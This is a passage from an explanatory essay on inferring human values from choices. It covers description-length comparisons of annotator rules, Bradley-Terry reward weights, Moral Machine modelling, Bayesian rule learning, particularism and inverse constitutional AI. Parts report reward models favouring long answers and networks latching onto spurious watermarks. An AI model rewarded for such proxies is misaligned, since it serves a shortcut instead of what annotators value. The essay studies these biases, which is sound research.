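The description lengths of the two rules could easily be swapped, and the same 100 choices would then favour "more accurate" by 7 bits. A program can compare the lengths of two texts in a few characters, but it might need an encyclopaedia to check their accuracy. In English, both rules take a couple of words, because the reader already knows what accuracy is. A fact-checking agency might have a one-letter code for it. Grünwald acknowledges that a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the two-part method is in danger of becoming arbitrary.

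One reply relies on the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a dataset differ by at most a constant, however large the dataset is. Wilkenfeld therefore says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes that transmit labels. But these results concern only the length of the shortest description, which can be almost the same in two languages even when it uses a different rule in each. A million more pairs of the same kind would add the same number of bits to both totals and leave the gap at 7 bits. To be rich in the sense Wilkenfeld needs, the data must include cases where the rules make different predictions.

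Rissanen's later work replaced the two-part code with a single code for a whole family of hypotheses, such as "annotators pick the longer answer, with some error rate". The penalty for a family then depends on how many different patterns of choices it could have fitted, rather than on how it is worded, which removes the arbitrary preference. In our example, however, the two families allow exactly the same probabilities for the 100 choices, so the penalty adds about 3.7 bits to each and the two tie at 50.6 bits.

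Chater and Vitányi face the same difficulty in psychology, where what counts as simple depends on how the mind represents things, and that is itself contentious. They add that people may fail to find the simplest pattern even if they would prefer it. With annotators there are two minds to consider, since a rule that is short for the analyst may not be short for the people whose choices she is explaining. (A later section covers the attempt to compress a person's whole behaviour into a reward and a planner.)

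### Fitting weights to the same choices

A developer who uses preference learning has no rule to state. Suppose she scores an answer as

r = w_L × length + w_A × accuracy

where each attribute is 1 for the answer that has more of it and 0 for the other. In all 100 pairs the scores then differ by w_L + w_A, and the Bradley-Terry model fits best when

σ(w_L + w_A) = 0.9, so w_L + w_A = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The judgements determine only the sum of the weights on length and accuracy, which is 2.2. The annotators may care only about length (weights of 2.2 and 0), only about accuracy (0 and 2.2), or even more about accuracy while disliking length (−1 and 3.2).

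Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, which selects one pair of weights from those that fit the data equally well, much as preferring the shortest rule selects one rule. The common choice is a small multiple of w_L² + w_A², which for a given sum is lowest when the weights are equal. The fitted weights are therefore about 1.1 each. For a pair in which the longer answer is less accurate, the two scores are equal and the model predicts 50%. This prediction comes from treating length and accuracy as equally important to annotators, not from uncertainty about the weights, and nothing in the model's output shows that other weights fit just as well.

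The even split also depends on the units. If the developer measures length in hundreds of words, and the longer answer always has 200 more words, the difference in length is 2 instead of 1. A smaller weight on length then has the same effect, so the penalty shifts weight towards length, and the fitted model predicts that 79% of annotators would pick a long inaccurate answer over a short accurate one. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, like the one Ng and Russell used, every split between two non-negative weights gets the same penalty in the original units, so the result depends on where the fitting algorithm stops.

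### Keeping every split open

Someone reasoning as in inverse reward design would keep every set of weights that fits the choices. For simplicity, suppose there are three candidates with equal priors: all the weight on length, an even split, and all the weight on accuracy. Each predicts that annotators pick the long, accurate answer 90% of the time, so after 100 choices each still has a probability of one third. When one answer is longer and the other more accurate, the average predicted probability that annotators pick the longer one is again 50%, but it now averages 90%, 50% and 10%.

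The difference matters when a chatbot has to act. Suppose it has three possible answers to a new question:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Reward if only length matters | Reward if both matter equally | Reward if only accuracy matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but inaccurate | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Short but accurate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Middling on both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

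A chatbot that follows the shortest rule gives the long inaccurate answer. One that maximises the evenly split Bradley-Terry score is indifferent between the first two answers, as is one that maximises expected reward over the three candidates. One that plans for the worst case gives the middling answer, which is worth 0.9 whatever the annotators care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot behaved similarly when it headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

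By being cautious, the chatbot passed over an answer that would be worth 2.2 if annotators care about only one attribute. The developer can make better use of the posterior by choosing which pairs to collect next. The candidates' predictions differ most on pairs in which the longer answer is the less accurate one, so those are the pairs to collect.

### Ten new pairs

Suppose she collects 10 such pairs, and annotators pick the accurate answer in 8 of them. "Longer" now has 92 successes and 18 exceptions, and "more accurate" has 98 successes and 12 exceptions.

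| | Stating the rule | The choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 5 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| More accurate | 12 | 54.8 | 66.8 |

Each new pair in which the annotators favour accuracy over length shifts the comparison by log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits towards "more accurate", and each in which they favour length shifts it back by the same amount. Eight pairs for accuracy and two for length give a net shift of 19 bits, which outweighs the 7-bit handicap and turns odds of 128 to 1 for "longer" into about 4,150 to 1 against. A lead of three pairs would have been enough, and even if "more accurate" had taken 50 bits more to state than "longer", a lead of 16 would have overcome the difference. The choice of language therefore affects how many pairs are needed, but not which rule is eventually favoured if the annotators consistently favour one attribute over the other.

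The new pairs also determine the Bradley-Terry weights. Ignoring the penalty, the model must now also satisfy σ(w_A − w_L) = 0.8, so w_A − w_L = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Since the weights sum to 2.2, accuracy gets 1.79 and length gets 0.41. Among the three Bayesian candidates, the probability of accuracy alone rises to 82%, that of the even split falls to 18%, and that of length alone falls below one in 600,000. A sample from this posterior will almost certainly contain only the first two, so the cautious chatbot now gives the short accurate answer, whose worst case is 1.1.

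All three methods now show that accuracy matters more than length, but they differ on whether length matters at all. The Bradley-Terry model gives length a positive weight, though with a standard error of 0.43 that weight could well be zero. The shortest rule omits it. Using both fitted weights would save only 0.6 bits on the choices, much less than the number of bits needed to mention length. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, the saving would be 6.4 bits, and mentioning length might be worthwhile. So a value may be missing from the shortest account of a dataset because people don't hold it, or just because the dataset is too small for mentioning it to shorten the account.

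*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives the general condition. A learner that compresses moves from a simple feature to a complex one when the bits saved per example, times the number of examples, exceed the extra bits needed to describe the complex feature. In our example, a pair whose attributes favour different options saves 1.9 bits on average if accuracy wins 80% of the time, so about four such pairs make up the 7 extra bits. If 1% of pairs are of this kind, the developer needs roughly 370 pairs in total, but if none are, no number of pairs is enough.

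Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour usually matched the right answer and was easy to learn, while its shape was more reliable but harder to learn. To measure a feature's complexity without choosing a language to describe it in, they added up the extra bits a network's predictions need before it has learned the feature. They used this measure to predict how much data it would take for networks to switch from one feature to the other, and across their experiments the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switches. If reward models learn in the same way, a model trained on pairs in which the longer answer is usually the more accurate one may learn to favour length, whatever the annotators valued. The even split between our two weights depended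 on someone supplying both attributes in advance.

More data did not always help. Every image also carried a watermark, which predicted the answer in training but was hard to memorise. With enough examples, the networks switched from using shape to using the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. A reward model could similarly memorise phrases often used by whichever chatbot wrote most of the accurate answers.

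*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among those annotators choose, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) says that reward models often score long responses highly whether or not they help. Pairs that separate length from accuracy are easiest to make in mathematics, where a solution can be shortened or padded without changing its answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took a language model's repeated attempts at school maths problems and paired correct solutions averaging 171 words with incorrect ones averaging 184. Such pairs can show what a reward model has learned. To find out what annotators value, a developer has to ask the annotators to judge the pairs, and even then the pairs separate only the attributes she thought of. If the accurate answers are also better organised, the annotators'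 choices could reflect either accuracy or organisation.

Some developers instead assume that length is a bias and remove its influence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with two such corrections, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

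## Finding short rules behind moral judgements

An analyst who compares "longer" with "more accurate" already has her candidate rules, but with moral verdicts she has to find them first, and there may be a great many. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, asked people in over two hundred countries whom a driverless car should kill when it can't spare everyone, and collected about forty million decisions. In one dilemma, the car can stay in its lane and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog crossing illegally, or swerve and kill a baby, a woman and a dog crossing legally. The dilemmas combine twenty types of character, including doctors, criminals and cats, with the car's position and the crossing signal to make millions of different cases.

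In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians and looked for a readable model that would predict them as well as a neural network does.

### Separating pattern from noise

Their starting model gives each side of the road a value:

v(side) = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, and uᵢ is the value of one such character. The second sum covers the principles, where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the principle's strength. One principle counts against a side if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other counts against people who are crossing illegally. The Boltzmann rule turns the two sides' values into a probability of saving each one. This "hybrid" model has 22 weights, 20 for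 the characters and 2 for the principles.

The usual way to improve a model is to look at the cases it gets most wrong. In a dataset this large, however, many of the biggest errors come from noise. Let f be the true tendency in each dilemma, g the model's prediction and y the data, which are f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared error is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

and no revision of the model can remove σ². Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same decisions and compared the readable model with the network's predictions instead of the data. This replaces σ² with terms that depend on the network's own error, which shrinks as the data grow. They call the method scientific regret minimisation, because an error counts only where a better prediction was possible. It works once the network's error is small enough, and they took that point to be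 where the network began to outperform the readable model.

The two comparisons pick out different cases. The hybrid model's largest error against the data was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and colleagues dismiss the 99.4% result as noise. It can't be ordinary sampling error, which would be about 1.5 percentage points for 649 people. A recording error seems more likely, though they don't identify one.

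The cases where the hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's were more useful. Many involved a human crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one, about 30% of participants chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27%, but the hybrid model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours humans over animals whatever the signal or the car's position. They then repeated the comparison and added further principles.

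| Model | What it contains | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | The two principles only | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | The values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | Both | 75.6% |
| First revision | Six contrasts: humans and animals, young and old, fit and fat, more and fewer, female and male, high and low status | 76.0% |
| Second revision | Further contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women and other people, and finer age bands | 76.4% |
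| Third revision | Pairs of conditions, such as humans rather than animals and in the car's path | 76.4% |
| Fourth revision | Sets of three conditions, such as the same pair and crossing illegally | 76.8% |
| Neural network | Over 3,000 parameters | 76.8% |

The final model matches the network's accuracy. Predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma is 80.4% accurate, but this overstates what is achievable because the majorities are calculated from the same decisions used to test the predictions. The remaining decisions, about a fifth, go against the majority in their own dilemma, and no rule based on the dilemma alone could predict them. They may come from carelessness or from different values.

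### How short is the rule?

The final model has 211 weights. The first 22 give an accuracy of 75.6%, and the other 189 add 1.2 percentage points. The extra weights still reduce the total description length. They improve the fit by about 0.038 bits per decision, or some 580,000 bits over the whole dataset, and encoding them at 20 bits each takes under 4,000 bits. So the shortest total description of a very large dataset can contain quite a long rule.

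The weights are also harder to interpret than they look. The final model gives a man a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, because separate principles account for the preference for humans. When one side has humans and the other animals, the humans get 1.034. They get a further 0.828 if they are in the car's path, and the animals lose 0.207 if they are in its path. Leaving the crossing signal aside, these principles give the humans a total advantage of 1.86 when they are in the car's path and 1.24 when the animals are. The car is always heading for one side or the other, so the decisions determine only these two totals. Weights of 0, 1.86 and −1.24 would give exactly the same predictions without any general principle in favour of humans. A penalty on squared weights would produce the published split, as with length and accuracy in the previous section.

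People supplied the wording of the rule. "Humans against animals" is short in English, but expressing it through the number of each character on each side takes a combination of at least twenty counts. An automatic search through pairs and triples of the original features did slightly better than the hybrid model and worse than the first revision. *Scientific regret minimisation* has since become partly automatic. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), a language model revises the readable model. The Moral Machine's designers, though, had used the same six contrasts to construct the dilemmas. Participants may hold principles about age and fitness that they would apply elsewhere, or they may just have noticed what each dilemma was about.

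Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on about 2,000 new participants. When the car was heading for someone crossing legally and the alternative was a dog, 89% saved an ordinary man but only 65% saved a criminal. Participants saved the criminal less often in all 18 such comparisons. In another test, the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a woman. When there was no crossing signal, 14% saved the man, compared with an average of 25% across legal and illegal crossings with a signal, so participants apparently gave him little benefit of the doubt.

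The remaining finding is less secure. In the Moral Machine data, 64% saved a boy crossing illegally in the car's path rather than an old man, but only 52% did when each had an adult with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the law but not the adults beside them. But in the supplementary results of the new experiment, the figures are 64% for the boy alone and 71% with the adults. Either the column labels are wrong or the difference was in the opposite direction in the new experiment.

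### Learning a rule from its violations

Children learn rules from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Many of the rules they learn prohibit doing something without prohibiting letting it happen. Some psychologists attribute this distinction to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that a rational learner could infer the distinction from examples.

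In the experiments in *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples in which someone broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but they applied it to failures to prevent the outcome only if the examples had included such failures.

The explanation relies on the size principle, under which the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples gains the most from them. If |h| is the number of kinds of case that rule h prohibits, and h prohibits all n examples, then

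P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) · (1/|h|)ⁿ

*Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable on the six-sided die as on the ten-sided one, because each number comes up with probability 1/6 on the first and 1/10 on the second. If she has one die of each size, there is an 83% chance that she picked the six-sided one.

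Suppose that a child can think of four ways of breaking a toy and four ways of letting one break. The narrow rule, "don't break toys", prohibits four kinds of case, and the wide rule, "don't break toys or let them break", prohibits eight. Each time an adult objects to an act of breaking, the odds on the narrow rule double. If the child starts with even odds, the narrow rule has a probability of 67% after one example, 89% after three and 97% after five. A single objection to letting a toy break rules out the narrow rule. In the previous section's terms, naming each example takes 2 bits under the narrow rule and 3 under the wide one.

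The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the rule prohibits. But adults may object only to what they notice, and they are more likely to notice a child throwing a cup than a child watching one roll off the table. In that case, examples that are all acts are poor evidence that the rule does not cover omissions, and a child who relies on the size principle will infer too narrow a rule.

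One example raises the probability only to 67%, yet *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people in the 2016 experiments drew the narrow conclusion from a single violation. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned that most rules concern acts and so expect the next one to as well, though an innate bias could also explain the result. If a learner starts out 90% confident that a new rule concerns acts, one example raises her confidence to 95%, but most of that confidence comes from the other rules she has learned.

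The same reasoning applies to who must follow a rule. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. Adults and older children used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule applied only to that group or to both. Children aged five and six tended to apply it to everyone, whatever the evidence. Overall, participants inferred the wider rule more often than a Bayesian learner that initially considered both possibilities equally likely. This counts against the view that people need a tribal bias to learn rules for particular groups.

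*Learning social rules* objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary in the way these are. A person can ask what a rule is for, find that it serves its purpose badly and improve it, as legislators do when they close a loophole. If the adults want toys to stay intact, the child who infers "don't break toys" will predict their objections accurately but be wrong about what they value. May adds that people revise their morality to make it consistent. For example, many Americans began to accept gay people in general after a relative or friend came out, although no authority had given them new examples of a rule.

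### Inferring how much others count

A person's choices can also show how much she cares about other people. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model someone's utility as a mixture of her own welfare and that of others:

Uᵢ = (1 − c) Rᵢ + c Σ aᵢⱼRⱼ

Rᵢ is her own welfare, Rⱼ is person j's, c is her overall concern for others and aᵢⱼ is how much she cares about j. Learning a separate aᵢⱼ for everyone she might meet would be hopeless, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive it from a few principles:

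aᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wₚfₚ(i, j)

Each fₚ is 1 if a particular relationship holds between the two and 0 otherwise. The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, helping each other directly, belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate, and both being people. The term φᵢⱼ covers any further reason she has to value j, such as love. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each choice.

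Suppose that c is 0.5, kinship has a weight of 0.3, being a person has a weight of 0.2 and every other weight is zero. A woman can give up 2 units of welfare so that someone else gains 6. If that person is her brother, her utility changes by −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.5. If that person is a stranger from another group, her utility changes by −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. With β = 5, she makes the sacrifice for her brother 92% of the time and for the stranger 12% of the time.

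As with length and accuracy, these two choices could be explained by a weight on either kinship or group membership, because her brother is both her kin and a member of her group. To tell which, an observer would need to see how she treats an unrelated member of her group. She would make the sacrifice for that person 12% of the time if the weight of 0.3 is on kinship and 92% of the time if it is on the group.

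Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the weights of people in the same group cluster around a shared average, so evidence about one member is also evidence about the others. The learner has to infer this average too. They simulated a society of 20 people in two groups and a learner that observed up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its relatives and its own group. The learner quickly inferred those people's weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group's. It also had trouble inferring who was helping whom directly, because such relationships were rare. The simulated people chose by the rule the learner assumed, so the test shows that it can recover weights of this form but doesn't show whether real people have them.

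*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies a similar model to 10,000 Moral Machine respondents who had each judged at least thirteen dilemmas. The model predicted their other verdicts better when each person had their own weights than when everyone shared one set, so some of what looks like noise in the pooled data reflects lasting differences between people.

### Do moral verdicts have a pattern at all?

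All these models assume that moral verdicts depend on a limited number of features in a regular way. Moral particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces their view to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part". Its best-known modern defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives two of his examples: returning what you borrowed is usually good, but not if you learn that the lender stole it, and telling the truth is usually good, but not to a Gestapo agent, even about the time of day.

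A finite rule could still account for such reversals. "Return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it" handles the first example, and the Moral Machine model contains many weights that apply only under certain conditions. Dancy's opponents can accept that context changes the force of every feature and still hold that some finite rule describes how it does so. To refute them, a particularist has to show that the list of conditions never ends.

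John McDowell argued that if we wrote down a good person's outlook as a set of rules, we would keep finding cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. The acts we call cruel, for example, may have nothing in common that we could state without moral terms. Someone who didn't share or at least understand our concern about cruelty couldn't work out from a list of cruel acts which new acts belonged on it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts.

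Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from the way our moral verdicts change as we learn ordinary facts. We think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each of us learned the word "right" from a limited number of cases, yet we can apply it to cases we have never met. They conclude that right acts must have a pattern that we could in principle describe in non-moral terms, because without one the cases we learned from would give us no guidance about new ones.

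A particularist can answer that learners do pick up a pattern, but that only people who already have certain concerns can see it, much as someone needs a sense of humour to learn what is funny. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument also leaves open how long a description of the pattern would be. A brain might learn the pattern as a neural network does, in thousands of connections that nobody could restate as principles. That would refute McDowell, but it would be little help to an analyst who wants a readable rule.

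*Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making* makes a more practical objection to particularism. In other fields, people can learn when to apply a rule and when not to, and models based on rules tend to outperform experts. This is a reason to consult rules when deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that a rule could reproduce all our moral judgements, since a model can outperform an expert and still make many mistakes.

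The Moral Machine result gives Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support. The neural network had no moral concerns and received only 42 numbers describing each dilemma, yet it predicted verdicts on dilemmas that were not in its training data. A rule with 211 weights predicted them equally well. So within this set of cases, verdicts follow a pattern that a learner can pick up without sharing anyone's outlook, and people can write most of that pattern down.

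But the designers had already decided which features could matter. In their dilemmas, nobody has made a promise, pushed anyone into the road or raised the person they might have to kill, and Dancy uses facts like these to reverse a verdict. A fixed list of features allows only a finite number of combinations, so a finite rule always exists, and the open question is how short it can be made.

The method also favours finding a pattern, because it treats a verdict that differs sharply from those on similar dilemmas as noise. That was probably right for the 649 people who seemed to prefer a dog and three cats. But particularists expect some isolated exceptions to be genuine, and the network would smooth those away too. The dispute is also about the verdicts of people with good moral judgement, whereas the model predicts those of anyone who visited the website. A more direct test would keep adding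 facts that the designers left out and check whether the readable model needs a few more weights each time or a new exception for almost every case.

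## Compressing annotators' choices into a constitution

Agrawal and colleagues had to think of each new moral principle themselves before they could test it. A language model can do some of this work by suggesting reasons why an annotator chose one answer over another. Findeis and colleagues used this ability to search for constitutions, a problem they call inverse constitutional AI (ICAI).

The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), developers write a list of principles, for example that a chatbot should not encourage illegal activity. A language model criticises an answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, then rewrites the answer. Later it compares pairs of answers, again using a random principle, and developers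 train the chatbot on these judgements. ICAI reverses the process by deriving principles from judgements.

Let pₒ be the annotators' original choices, c a constitution, and p_M(c) the choices that a language model M makes when told to follow c. The problem is to find

argmax over c of agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed, usually five. Findeis and colleagues describe this as compression, but in a looser sense than the minimum description length principle, because the formula limits the number of principles and not their length. The formula also depends on the language model, M, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

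### The five steps

The method first shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, with the annotator's choice marked, and asks for rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. One prompt asks for likely rules. A second tells the model that the annotator was picking out bad answers, and asks for rules that select something bad. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule.

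This gives a large number of rules, many of them nearly identical. In the second step, an embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these numbers to group the rules. The third step keeps one randomly chosen rule from each group.

In the fourth step, a language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and either votes for one of the two answers or marks the rule as not relevant. The last step discards rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n. With 65 pairs, a rule that is relevant to 40 and right on 26 of them scores 12. A rule that is relevant to only 8 pairs and right on all of them scores 8, and one that is relevant to only 6 is discarded even if it is right on all of them.

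Testing and filtering matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these two steps with a random selection of rules, agreement fell from 87% to 52% on one dataset and from 66% to 41% on another. A language model can nearly always suggest a reason for a single choice, but many of these reasons don't apply to any other choice. For example, when Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, it produced a rule about a hot sauce, "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq".

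### Known principles and reversed choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial choices that followed known principles, with three principles per dataset and ten pairs per principle. They then used the majority choices from AlpacaEval, in which four people compared each of 648 pairs of answers. They inferred constitutions from 65 of these pairs and tested them on 65 others, then repeated the test with every choice reversed. The models were versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024, which later models have long overtaken.

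| Choices to reproduce | Model | Agreement with no constitution | Agreement with an inferred constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| True, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
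| AlpacaEval, reversed, with 324 pairs for inference and 324 for testing | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |

The right constitution is known only for the artificial datasets, but Findeis and colleagues tested each inferred constitution on the same 30 pairs from which they had inferred it. The method recovered the principles only roughly. One constitution for the arbitrary tastes includes a rule to choose the answer that "involves a humorous pet-owner interaction", although the choices depended on whether the pet was a cat, and all the stories were meant to be funny. The paper describes another taste as green over blue, but this is probably reversed, because the best constitution favours blue in two of its five principles and still reproduces 29 of the 30 choices.

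On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often with a constitution than without one. It already agreed with most of their choices, so there was little room to improve. The reversed choices are a better test of whether a constitution can change the model's judgements, and on those it increased agreement by a large amount. The principles inferred from the reversed choices included choosing the answer that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic".

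A much simpler rule did better, however. Reversing the verdicts GPT-4o gives without a constitution matches 72.3% of the reversed choices, as does the best of the six inferred constitutions. That constitution is 23 words long, not counting the opening words that all its principles share, so it takes 115 bits to state at 5 bits a word. A rule that is right 72.3% of the time saves 0.15 bits per choice, or about 10 bits over the 65 test pairs. The constitution would therefore need about 770 choices to save as many bits as it takes to state. "Do the opposite" takes only 1 bit if the sender and receiver have already agreed on it as the alternative to the usual verdict.

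Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles of this kind may produce an "opposite persona" that reverses the model's usual preferences, even on pairs that none of the principles covers. If so, the constitution worked on these data mainly as a single instruction to reverse those preferences.

### Two groups and a preference for length

A constitution could also help explain a known difference between groups. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b higher than other participants did, and people born in another region ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Findeis and colleagues inferred one constitution from 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral-7b, and another from 80 pairs in which the second group rejected Llama-2-7b.

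| Choices to reproduce | No constitution | First group's constitution | Second group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Second group | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

The first group's constitutions are mostly about concision. In the best one, four of the five principles favor answers that are concise or avoid repetition. The second group's constitutions are more varied, but often favor more detail.

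These figures come from the same pairs that were used to produce the constitutions, because there were too few to hold any back. The selection of pairs is a bigger problem. Mistral-7b wins in all 30 of the first group's pairs, so if its answers tend to be shorter than those of other models, a rule favouring concision will fit the choices even if nobody cared about length. The choices of people from elsewhere who chose Mistral-7b might have produced the same constitution. To find out whether a preference for short answers distinguishes the group, we would also need pairs in which its members rejected Mistral-7b, and pairs from everyone else.

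Findeis and colleagues also inferred constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena users. These raised agreement with the users' choices from 83.3% to 93.1% for one user, who had made 12 choices, and from 88.9% to 94.4% for the other, who had made 9. That is about one more correct choice for the first user and, averaged over six runs, half a choice for the second.

The method can also search for biases across a whole dataset. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, selected by hand those that suggested a bias, and had GPT-4o-mini apply them to over 13,000 pairs. Each cell below shows how often a principle predicted the choice correctly when it was relevant, then the share of pairs to which it was relevant.

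| Choose the answer that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| repeats itself or includes redundant material | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| puts staying neutral ahead of informing the user | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

The first row shows that people in Chatbot Arena and PRISM chose the longer answer somewhat more often than not, but not that they liked overlong answers. GPT-4o-mini treated the principle as relevant to 97% of pairs. It is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overlong answer, so the model was probably voting for whichever answer was longer. The word "overly" may come from the prompt that asked for rules selecting something bad. When GPT-4o-mini found redundant information in one answer, people usually chose the other.

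### Many constitutions for the same choices

Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can correlate with annotators' choices without causing them. Three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval choices produced a constitution that favoured verbose or redundant answers. The researchers doubt that any annotator consciously followed such a rule, but they still consider it worth knowing about because a reward model trained on the same data could learn it. That is a sound reason to inspect a dataset, but it doesn't show what the annotators wanted.

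ICAI uses only the original choices, so it can't show that redundancy caused a choice. That would require removing the redundancy from the chosen answer and asking people to choose again. ICAI also can't show that a bias is absent, because it may never have generated the relevant principle, or may have discarded it for applying to too few pairs. A later section covers constitutions built from annotators' written reasons, as in *Beyond Preferences* (2026).

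The inferred constitution isn't unique either. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect" when quite different models fit the same data about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI on PRISM twice, once with the language model DeepSeek v3.1 and once with GPT-4o-mini. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. The first favours answers that express understanding of the user's concern, cover more areas of conflict or stay in character. The second favours answers that invite the user to say more, give advice on cash flow or avoid mentioning recipes that failed. Someone who read only the first would probably conclude that the participants cared about empathy.

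Even when the right constitution is known, it is hard to measure how closely an inferred one matches it. Henneking and Beger built a dataset from five known principles and had a language model rate the similarity of constitutions from 1 to 10. Against the correct constitution, an inferred one scored 5.0 and one about unrelated tastes scored 2.2. But the correct constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself.

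One response is to collect more candidate reasons for each choice. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model take on several personas that debate why one answer won, and derives principles from their arguments. On two sets of preferences about creative writing, this predicted choices better on average than ICAI-style principles did, and language models preferred the resulting constitutions. A debate may well bring up a consideration that a single explanation misses. But all the personas are guessing at the reasons for someone else's choice, and a longer list of plausible reasons makes the Rashomon effect worse unless the data can distinguish between them.

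### When the principles disagree

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not a complete decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. They divide ICAI into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator model (a language model, not a person) applies each principle to each pair of answers and records a vote or "not applicable". An executor turns the votes, or the text of the constitution, into a verdict. In ICAI the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and both answers, so nobody sees how it weighs one principle against another.

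We can see the difficulty by applying four principles to the necklace replies from the first section. We shortened the principles from a constitution for AlpacaEval, but we invented the accuracies and votes.
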